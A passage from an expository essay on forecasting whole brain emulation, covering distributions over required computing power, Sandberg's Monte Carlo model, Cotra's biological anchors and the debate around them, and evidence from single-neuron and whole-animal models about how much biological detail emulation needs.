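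A laboratory that had promised to pay for all the computing an emulation needed could use the arithmetic mean to estimate its average bill, since the bill grows in proportion to the FLOP/s. The average date when the hardware will be available depends instead on the mean exponent, because at a steady rate of progress in computing, each factor of ten in the requirement adds the same number of years. At the Roadmap's rates, using the arithmetic mean would put that date 24 to 41 years too late.

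The median can mislead too, at least when the weights are assigned to a few widely spaced figures. Moving one percentage point from 10^15 to 10^18 would raise the median in this example a thousandfold, even though the underlying beliefs would have barely changed. It is usually better to keep the running total of the weights and use it to answer particular questions. With these weights, a computer that performs 10^18 FLOP/s, a little less than El Capitan, has an 80% chance of being fast enough, and one that performs 10^22 has a 95% chance.

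### Drawing the level of detail at random

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) carries this kind of uncertainty through to an estimated date for the first emulation. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each, the first emulation arrives once a project can afford enough computing power, scanning can capture a whole human brain in enough detail, and neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a working model.

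For the computing power, he assumes that scale separation occurs at some level of detail and draws that level from a bell curve. The curve is centred around the compartment model, in line with the consensus at the 2007 workshop, with a standard deviation of one level. If the centre is exactly level 5, about two-thirds of the draws fall between levels 4 and 6. He then uses the Roadmap's figures to convert the level into operations per second.

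The project's budget is a random amount between a million and a billion dollars, with each factor of ten equally likely. For the price of computing, Sandberg repeatedly resampled historical data collected by Koh and Magee and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, so progress eventually levels off in every scenario. Serious work on scanning starts within the following 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate how long an open-ended scientific problem will take.

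In the model, emulation has a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 if it ever arrives. Of the successful scenarios, 2.4% finish before 2040, a quarter before 2053, and three-quarters before 2080.

The published dates assume that emulation eventually arrives, so they leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become good enough. With those scenarios included, the chance of an emulation before 2064 is about 40%. The omitted scenarios are also likely to be the ones that require simulating the brain in fine detail, so the published dates lean towards brain models that need less computing power. Leaving out these scenarios removes part of the worst case, whereas the arithmetic mean lets the worst case dominate.

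Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In the scenarios where neuroscience or scanning comes last, a brain model that needs less computing power would not have brought the date forward, because powerful enough computers already existed. An early arrival is also weak evidence about the level of detail, since some early scenarios have a coarse brain model and others have a demanding one along with a well-funded project or rapid progress in hardware.

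The assumed path of computer prices affects the dates even more. With an older set of price data from the economist William Nordhaus, 51% of scenarios never produce an emulation, and the median date among the rest is 2059. A plain exponential curve has no ceiling, but it gives a later median of 2115 because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. The medians of the three versions span 56 years, even though all three use the same distribution over levels of detail.

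Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), and describes this as roughly the protein level. That equals 10^33 instructions per second, but the Roadmap's figure for the protein level is 10^26 FLOP/s. The unit may just be mislabeled. If the simulation also used MIPS in place of FLOP/s, however, it overestimated the required computing power by a factor of a million, and its hardware dates are too late.

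Sandberg advises taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines probabilities that he guessed. It lets users change one guess and see how the predicted date changes.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used a distribution for the brain's computing power in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report forecasts "transformative AI" rather than brain emulation, estimating when developers could afford to train AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, notes that her estimate of the brain's size adapts Carlsmith's.

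According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra compares the total computing needed for training with six biological quantities, which she calls anchors. The totals are in FLOP because they count all the operations in a training run, not operations per second.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 FLOP |
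| Genome | 10% | 10^33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 FLOP |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 FLOP |
| More than all of these | 10% | |

Every anchor except evolution depends on the brain's FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does between birth and age 32. For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumes that a transformative program does about as much computing as a brain per second of experience, and then estimates how much experience it must be trained on. That depends on the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the program made it better or worse. Her horizons run from one second to about 32 years. The genome anchor uses the same computing per second, but the program has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. For the evolution anchor,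 she assumes that the average ancestor with neurons computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about 10^21 such ancestors were alive at any time.

Cotra then projected how quickly training would become affordable as prices fell, algorithms improved and companies spent more. Her weighted result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. The median was 2090 with more conservative settings, meaning those that give later dates, and 2040 with more aggressive ones. According to Epoch AI, she considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the brain's computing power.

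In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Scott Alexander, who reports the change in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), thinks even the original forecast got most things right and was wrong mainly because of one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to later data from Epoch AI, the improvement was about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect the computing effectively available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. She had based the 30% figure mainly on a study of image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

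The brain figures distorted the forecast much less. Alexander reports that using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. Rapid growth also limits the effect of errors in the brain figures. Growth of 3.6-fold a year crosses twelve orders of magnitude in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year does so in about 12. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by three years at the faster rate and by between five and six at the slower one.

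Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had identified part of the problem earlier. Alexander quotes his complaint that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving time of computing prices and for progress in algorithms. Cotra used distributions where she expected uncertainty, but the largest error turned out to be in a point estimate. The draft therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Nobody can score the forecast until transformative AI arrives, but this history supports using distributions, provided that forecasters apply them to every input that matters.

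### Bounds on a date

Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her draft, accepts most of the criticism of it. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through the enormous trial-and-error training runs it describes, and he expects obstacles other than computing power. Climate models, as he understands them, are meant to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. Cotra's method, by contrast, leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so in his view it cannot pinpoint the year transformative AI will arrive.

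He thinks it can still limit the range of plausible dates. According to the draft, by 2060 developers will be able to afford to train programs ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computing. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. If developers can afford the computing that even the highest estimates require, a sceptic has to explain what else will stand in the way for decades.

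| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

These probabilities are Karnofsky's own judgments, not outputs of Cotra's model. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects he would translate into a probability of 60 to 65%. He lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. His ranges are wide enough to contain most serious disagreement, which makes them hard to refute but limits how useful they are for planning.

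By his argument, the high brain estimates are more useful as an upper bound on the hardware date than as the default. That bound is only as reliable as the projected price of computing, and it does not limit when the finished system will arrive. In a quarter of Sandberg's successful scenarios, an emulation arrives after 2080, sometimes because neuroscience progressed slowly even though the computers had been ready for years.

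### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a program with abilities as broad as a human's. He argues that people can often foresee that a technology will come but almost never when, and that estimates based on brains do not change this. Evolution found the human brain through a different kind of search from the one researchers are using to find AI. Unless someone can connect the two, the amount of computing in evolution's search is little help in predicting when researchers will succeed.

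He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, recounts that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did and gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Some of his criticism applies to probability distributions in particular. He warns that alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty will probably give a long report more authority. Readers see the care behind the numbers and trust them more, when the right conclusion may be that the method is too unreliable to use at all.

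In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Yudkowsky's essay gives the impression that Cotra's draft assumes AI will come from present-day machine learning. He points out that the draft, like his own defence of it, offers bounds and does not claim to know the path to AI. Others replied that the estimates help correct a common mistake. Many people treat the brain's computing power as a minimum that AI must reach, and then expect AI in the next century. A well-researched "soft upper bound" gives them a reason to consider earlier dates.

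Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. In his essay, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy argues that new ideas can only reduce the computing AI needs, so the estimate is at least an upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance can also increase it. The first builders may waste several orders of magnitude more computing than biology uses, which would put the amount they need above the bound. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the bound as firm. It does not apply to Karnofsky's ranges, which leave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2100.

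Events since then have favoured each side on a different point. Alexander writes that no change of method has yet disrupted the measurements, and that progress has been about as smooth as Cotra's approach requires. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, although it now seems likely to come from existing methods rather than a new one.

The objection is weaker against a forecast of brain emulation. AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain model does, but an emulation is by definition a brain model, so it needs whatever computing that model needs. The distribution over levels therefore belongs in Sandberg's model, though it may not belong in Cotra's. Yudkowsky's doubts about dates still apply to Sandberg's guess at how long the neuroscience will take.

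### When the weights are guesses

Another objection, which applies to emulation as much as to AI, is that under deep uncertainty the weights are just guesses expressed as percentages. Alexander lists a version of this among the bad arguments against Cotra's forecast: "probabilities are meaningless and just cover up that you don't really know". He answers that correcting one input, progress in algorithms, would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations, so the exercise must have contained real information.

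Measurable inputs are useful because errors in them can be found. Five years of data were enough to show that the assumed rate of progress in algorithms was wrong. The weights given to different levels of detail can't yet be tested in a comparable way, because nobody has built a human brain emulation at any level and seen whether it works. These weights rest on expert opinion, and a forecaster could hold mistaken ones for decades without finding out.

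But a single default is still a guess. Using only 10^22 FLOP/s means giving that estimate a weight of 100%, which hardly anyone would defend if asked directly. Alexander makes a related point about people who treat a forecast's flaws as a reason to carry on as before. A flawed forecast can be wrong in either direction, so its flaws don't justify assuming the comfortable outcome.

A practical response is to try several sets of weights and see which conclusions hold under all of them. Suppose a sceptic of coarse models replaces the invented weights above with another invented set: 5% on 10^13, 20% on 10^15, 30% on 10^18, 30% on 10^22 and 15% on 10^25. The median rises a thousandfold to 10^18, and the chance that 10^15 is enough falls from 50% to 25%, but the chance that 10^22 is enough falls only from 95% to 85%. Both forecasters would therefore expect a machine built for the compartment model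 to be fast enough, and could plan together on that basis without settling their dispute about biology.

The two forecasters could not agree on whether a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s was worth building to emulate a human brain. That decision depends on weights nobody can check, and the decision-maker may do better with a rule that needs no probabilities. Reporting only the median would have hidden this problem, because each forecaster would have given a single confident figure without showing how much of it came from the weights.

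## How much biological detail does brain function depend on?

High and low estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the level, if any, at which the brain has scale separation, meaning that a model can predict the brain's behaviour at that level without simulating the finer details below it. Researchers have looked for that level in two ways. Some take a detailed model of one neuron and test how small a simpler model can be and still reproduce its output. Others simulate a whole nervous system using very simple model neurons and check how much of the animal's behaviour the simulation reproduces.

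### Imitating one neuron

In a basic spiking model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when their sum passes a threshold. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that do some processing of their own. Two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Much of this is due to the NMDA receptor, a protein at many excitatory synapses that lets current through only if the synapse has just received a signal and the voltage nearby has already risen. The first input therefore makes the second more effective. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh et al., 2022) simulated pairs of inputs and found that NMDA receptors could make the neuron fire when the gap between the two was short.

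In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how hard it is to imitate a cortical neuron. They fed lifelike spike trains into the 1,278 input channels of a compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron common in the cortex. They then trained deep networks, which pass information through layers of simple units, to predict the model's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond from those inputs alone.

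An artificial neural network needed seven layers to imitate the neuron accurately, or five to eight in the published version of 2021. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a research summary from the same university, this one cell took 600 to 900 simple units. Without NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer between input and output was enough, so one kind of receptor accounted for most of the depth. This looks like good evidence for a high default, since a molecular detail determined whether the neuron was fairly simple or behaved like a small network.

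The network had about 10 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, so one neuron requires 2 × 10^7 operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 per second. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

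This figure seems too high because it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each. It is also about twice the corrected total for a compartment model, so the substitute may need more computing power than the model it replaces, and may just be the wrong kind of substitute.

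### A thousandfold smaller substitute

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that Beniaguev and colleagues' model of a neuron was larger than necessary because it was a convolutional network. Such a network keeps no memory from one moment to the next, so it has to work out the neuron's state each time from a long window of past inputs. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltage and chemistry.

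In a similar model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, each synapse keeps a trace of its recent spikes, which fades over a few milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the current values of about 20 memory units to update the units, each of which fades at its own learned rate. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as though they sat on the same branch of a dendrite, and passes only the 45 branch totals to the small network.

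Spieler and colleagues trained both versions on the data from the earlier experiment and scored them the same way, by the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed 0.991 as good enough.

| Model of the neuron | Parameters | Spike score | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
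|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | About 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 0.991 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | Above 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

The FLOP/s figures are not from the paper. They apply the calculation above to each parameter count, so they are only rough.

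With the same data and standard, the estimate for a whole brain fell by a factor of more than a thousand in about three years. The earlier figure of 2 × 10^21 was enough computing power for one type of network, but it was weak evidence of how much the neuron requires. The new figure is also a sufficient amount, and a better design may lower it again.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model in the table's last row is the plain spiking neuron, with a total that leaks away over time. It ranks about one pair of milliseconds in 11 wrongly, compared with one in 110 for a model that just meets the standard, so activity inside the dendrites matters for the output of the neuron being modeled. But including this activity takes only four to six times as many parameters as leaving it out, a much smaller increase than the step from a spiking model to a compartment model.

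Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of the ELM neuron to find out which ones it needed. Accuracy fell when they took out the hidden layer, allowed fewer than 10 to 20 memory units, or left no unit able to hold information for around 25 milliseconds. Branch-ELM did worse when they shuffled the synapses so that neighbours no longer shared a branch. A brain scan may therefore have to show where on the dendrite each synapse sits, even if the model only adds neighbouring inputs together.

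Other compact models have also worked. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) describes one by Ujfalussy and colleagues that splits the dendritic tree into a few simple units. After they fitted it to a detailed compartment model, its activity closely resembled that model's. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review in which Herz and colleagues concluded that models with only a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some processing in dendrites.

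### How far the single-neuron result reaches

The low figure needs to be raised somewhat because the simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, while a human neuron may have 10,000 synapses. If the number of parameters grows in proportion, Branch-ELM would need about 10^19 FLOP/s for a whole brain, the same as the corrected figure for a spiking model.

Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) found that deep networks predict the output of pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex less accurately for humans than for rats. The human cells have larger, more branched dendrites and steeper NMDA effects. But the comparison used convolutional networks, the kind that had overestimated the computation needed for the layer 5 cell by a factor of a thousand, so it doesn't show how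 many operations a better-suited model of a human neuron would need.

The experiment also does not test whether details missing from the original compartment model matter. Its target was a simulation rather than a living cell, so if that simulation left out important chemistry, an imitation could match it perfectly and still be wrong about the brain. Supporters of the high default can therefore accept the thousandfold reduction and still argue for modelling metabolites or proteins.

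The amount of detail needed also depends on which output is being predicted. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) recounts that in 2003 Poirazi and Mel needed only a two-layer network to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues needed much larger networks to predict the timing of individual spikes. If the rest of the brain responds only to average firing rates, most of that precision is unnecessary.

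The precise timing of spikes probably matters to brain function to some extent. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people recognise images too quickly for their neurons to average many spikes, and that some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons they connect fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. In their view, the evidence that spike timing is essential was still incomplete in 2008.

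### The worm

Researchers have also tried to model whole nervous systems, because studying single neurons cannot show whether small errors matter once thousands of cells interact. The obvious place to start is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, because it has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has produced a convincing emulation of it.

A lack of computing power cannot be the reason. Even if each of the 302 neurons had 10,000 compartments, as the Roadmap assumes for human neurons, a compartment model would need only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics card can supply.

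A wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system is not enough to emulate it, as people who doubt that brain emulation is possible often point out. The diagram shows where the synapses are but not how strongly each one acts. Researchers have to measure those strengths in living worms, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements were still missing because the neurons are so small.

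Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that recording all of a worm's neurons remains difficult. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and bends into shapes that no current tracking software can follow.

Adding the missing measurements would not make a model need much more computing power, because a synaptic strength is one number per synapse and even coarse models include a parameter for it. The worm would support a high estimate only if a model with correctly measured strengths still failed, and nobody has yet been able to build such a model.

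According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine incomplete data on the worm's wiring diagram with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. This is weak evidence about the neurons, because a crude model can also look convincing. Collins describes a 2012 simulation by Palyanov and colleagues that moved like a worm even though it represented the muscles as springs on a wire frame.

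A better approach would be to switch individual neurons on and off with light (optogenetics) and measure how all the others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report proposals to do this for the worm's entire nervous system. If a simple model built from those measurements failed, the cause would much more likely be missing biological detail than missing data.

### The fruit fly

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its brain has proved easier to model. Collins made two estimates of the computing power needed to model the fly's brain. For a model of the network alone, he multiplied 135,000 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, and got about 10^9 FLOP/s. He thought integrate-and-fire neurons were "almost certainly" too simple, so he also multiplied this figure by 1.2 million, Izhikevich's estimate of the operations per second needed to simulate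 a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and got 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

In the second estimate, Collins mistakenly multiplied the 1.2 million operations per neuron by the number of spikes that arrive at synapses every second. Multiplying by the number of neurons instead gives 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s if every neuron is a single compartment. If each neuron has a separate compartment for each of its 1,000 synapses, which is closer to what he had in mind, the total is 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the printed figure. His estimate for the honeybee, 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, contains the same mistake.

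In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues tested the kind of model that Collins had dismissed. They used the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and modeled each of its roughly 140,000 neurons as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. At Izhikevich's count of five operations per neuron per millisecond, updating the neurons takes about 7 × 10^8 operations a second, close to Collins's lower estimate.

The team then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The simulated activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Schons, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and an act of grooming. Shiu's team also used it to predict which neurons would activate the motor neurons for feeding, and confirmed predictions by activating those neurons with light in living flies. Successful predictions are better evidence than a match to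 existing recordings, because modellers can't adjust a model to fit results they don't yet have.

The model left out a great deal, however. Its neurons had no shape, so it could not simulate anything that happens inside dendrites. Schons writes that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and that the model did not fly, socialise, learn or sing. He is not an independent judge, since he and Shiu both worked on the 2025 report on brain emulation, but he had no reason to exaggerate these limitations.

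One reason integrate-and-fire neurons worked in a fly but did so badly at imitating a single cortical cell is that the fly model had to meet a lower standard. It needed to activate the right neurons at roughly the right rates, whereas the cortical models had to time each spike to the millisecond. Feeding and grooming are also fairly direct responses, in which signals pass from sensory neurons to motor neurons along strong, inherited connections. The result may therefore depend mostly on the wiring and little on how each cell processes its inputs. Fly neurons also differ from cortical pyramidal cells, so success in modeling one is limited evidence about the other.

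Earlier fly models also suggest that wiring matters. Collins describes a simulation of more than 20,000 fly neurons in which Huang and colleagues compared connections estimated from real anatomy with random ones. Both networks used the same simple neurons, but the one with realistic connections was less prone to runaway activity and produced more varied firing patterns.

Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga built part of the fly's visual system from even simpler units and set each connection's initial strength based on its number of synapses. After they trained the network to track objects in videos, its units responded selectively to the orientation and direction of movement, as real neurons do. But the training adjusted the connections, so it could have made up for some of what the simple units lacked.

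### Zebrafish and mice

The larval zebrafish is the first vertebrate for which researchers might soon have both a wiring diagram and recordings of most of the brain. Its body is transparent, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that microscopes can now follow activity in nearly all of its brain. Several teams have also imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, though people are still correcting the reconstructions.

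Large recordings of neural activity let researchers measure how well a model predicts a brain's future activity from its past. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann et al., 2025) provides a standard test of this, using recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a deep network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The network predicted how neurons would respond to natural videos and to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots.

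These studies show how much of a brain's activity a model can predict without any biophysics, but they help little in determining how much detail an emulation needs. A deep network can learn that one group of neurons tends to become active after another without containing anything that corresponds to the synapses between them. Such a network is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it may fail when an experimenter removes a neuron or adds a drug. Its success is more relevant to estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks.

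No one has emulated a whole zebrafish, fly or mouse. *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (Allen Institute, 2026) reports estimates that full zebrafish and fly emulations are three to eight years away. For mice, which have about 70 million neurons, it mentions models of parts of the brain, such as a section of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the report on which the article is based, so these forecasts come partly from people who build such models.

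### What a short behaviour cannot test

A fly extends its mouthparts towards sugar in a fraction of a second, and a model can reproduce this with synapses that never change. This is evidence against the claim that every behaviour needs molecular detail, but hardly any evidence against the claim that learning does, because it doesn't test the chemistry by which synapses store memories.

Simple model neurons can learn some things. Collins describes how Ardin and colleagues modelled a desert ant's brain using Izhikevich's neurons and a rule that weakened certain synapses whenever the simulated ant saw a view along its route. The ant could then find its way by moving towards the most familiar view. But the modellers chose both the learning rule and the task. Their result shows that a simple rule is enough for one kind of navigation, but not whether the same rule would reproduce the rest of what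 an ant learns or how quickly it forgets.

Long-run stability is another problem. Neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, which makes them more likely to fire together again and strengthens the connections further. Real brains have slower processes that keep this in check. A model that got these processes slightly wrong could behave normally for an hour and later fall silent or have something like a seizure. Shiu's model avoids this problem because its synapses are fixed and most of its neurons are silent.

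Signalling chemicals can also change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom note that these chemicals can shift a network from one stable pattern of activity to another. A hungry fly, for example, responds to lower concentrations of sugar than a well-fed one. A model fitted only to hungry flies could reproduce their feeding very well but fail once the flies have eaten. Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models still largely omit these effects.

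Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a better test, which is to train an insect or a snail before scanning its brain and then see whether the emulation shows the trained response. Scanning untrained animals too would help, because a model that captured only what is typical of the species would respond the same way for both groups. The emulation should then learn something new and remember it as long as the animal would, which for a honeybee can be months. People who claim to have "uploaded" a fly because the emulation feeds, walks or grooms have not yet shown any of this.

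### Running one circuit at several levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's "gold standard" test, described earlier, would show where a simplified model begins to differ from a detailed one. They also propose emulating the same circuit at several resolutions and comparing each emulation with the nervous tissue itself. If a coarse emulation does what the tissue does, there is scale separation at that level or a coarser one, at least for that circuit. They add that an emulation only has to predict the details that matter for the circuit's function.

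For a fair test, all the models should have the same wiring, receive the same inputs and be fitted to the same recordings. The experimenters would then test them on new inputs and on changes to the circuit, such as silencing a neuron or blocking a receptor. Some disagreement between a model and the real circuit is unavoidable, because the circuit never responds exactly the same way twice. A model is too coarse only if its errors are clearly larger than that natural variation and a more detailed model reduces them.

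Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute carried out part of this test in 2020. They built two versions of the 230,000-neuron model of mouse visual cortex, with the same connections in each. One used detailed compartment models for the neurons at its centre, and the other used simple point neurons throughout. Both produced similar distributions of firing rates. The shape of the neurons and the currents inside them made little difference to that output, as long as the modellers could adjust the synaptic strengths in each version.

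The result is good evidence that a coarse model can reproduce a network's average activity. It does not show that the two versions would produce spikes at the same times, and neither had to learn. Both could also be wrong in the same way, because even the more detailed version left out most of the chemistry.

A full test would need a much finer model for comparison, and computing power is no longer the main obstacle to building one. The Roadmap's metabolite model would require about 10^24 FLOP/s for a human, after the correction described earlier. If the requirement scales in proportion to the number of neurons, a fly would need about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, slightly less than El Capitan provides. An experiment could need less by running the simulation slower than real time.

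The right values for a detailed model are hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work by Achard and De Schutter, who found that very different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity in a neuron. A detailed model can therefore match every available recording and still have the wrong internal values, which would make it useless as a standard for judging simpler models. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest practising on computer-generated brain tissue, where every value is known, and on well-studied systems such as the retina. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. Such data sets are still very rare.

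The test may also give different results for different functions. Simulating simple spiking neurons could be enough to reproduce feeding, while long-term memory could require simulating proteins. One brain region might also need more detail than another. An emulation could then combine several levels of detail, and might need far less computing power than the total listed for the finest level.

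## What brain simulations cost to run

The estimates so far come from counting a brain model's operations on paper. Several teams have simulated millions or billions of neurons. Their machines needed far more nominal computing power than such counts suggest, mainly because processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

### Counting operations

Zanichelli and colleagues use a method from Skocik and Long (2014). A modeller counts the arithmetic operations in one update of a model neuron and one update of a model synapse, then scales up:

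FLOP/s = updates per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Simulations of this kind typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10^4 times a second. Synapses often account for most of the computation because they far outnumber neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues apply the method to two scenarios. In the simple scenario, the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, and each spike that reaches a synapse has an effect that rises and fades along a fixed curve. In the "moderately complex" scenario, each neuron has five compartments, each modeled with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Its synapses also weaken temporarily when rapid spikes use up their resources, then recover when the spikes stop.

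| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | About 5 × 10^12 | About 1 gigabyte |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 2 × 10^11 | 5–10 × 10^15 | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14 assumed | About 10^19 | 1–3 petabytes |

The mouse and human requirements come from the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which gives one set of figures without specifying the scenario. Assuming 10^14 synapses and ten operations per update gives the human figure. The fly's requirements are a rough calculation using the same ten operations and about 20 bytes of memory per synapse. They are consistent with the report's conclusion that a single modern GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI software, could simulate a fly brain in either scenario.

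The report's FLOP/s figures are for 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. Supercomputers such as El Capitan are rated on 64-bit numbers, which take more work to process. A typical resting voltage for a neuron is -65 millivolts, and near that value a 16-bit number can change only in steps of about 0.06 millivolts. Many of the voltage changes in 0.1 milliseconds are smaller than that, so the computer would round them away unless the programmer found another way to store the voltage. A real simulation may therefore need more precise arithmetic, which would take more computation than the estimate allows for.

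Neither scenario is an upper bound on the computing power needed. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even the moderately complex scenario is far from full biophysical detail. A highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Both scenarios also leave out glial cells, signalling chemicals and long-term changes in synapses, so the emulations they describe could not form new memories.

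### A run from 2006

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation that provides a check on estimates made by counting operations. It ran on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer and modeled 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The run used a nominal capacity of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

To run in real time, the simulation would have needed 5,942 times the capacity, assuming that its speed grew in proportion:

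1.15 × 10^13 × 5,942 ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The simulation used about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 6 × 10^6 per synapse. Scaling by neurons, a human brain with 10^11 neurons would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Scaling by synapses instead gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain with 10^15 synapses. The second estimate is 20 times higher because the simulated neurons had only 500 synapses each, while a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses has 10,000 per neuron.

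These figures are close to the Roadmap's total for a compartment model (10^22 as printed, about 10^21 after correction), but largely by coincidence, because the Roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron and the Blue Gene neurons had six.

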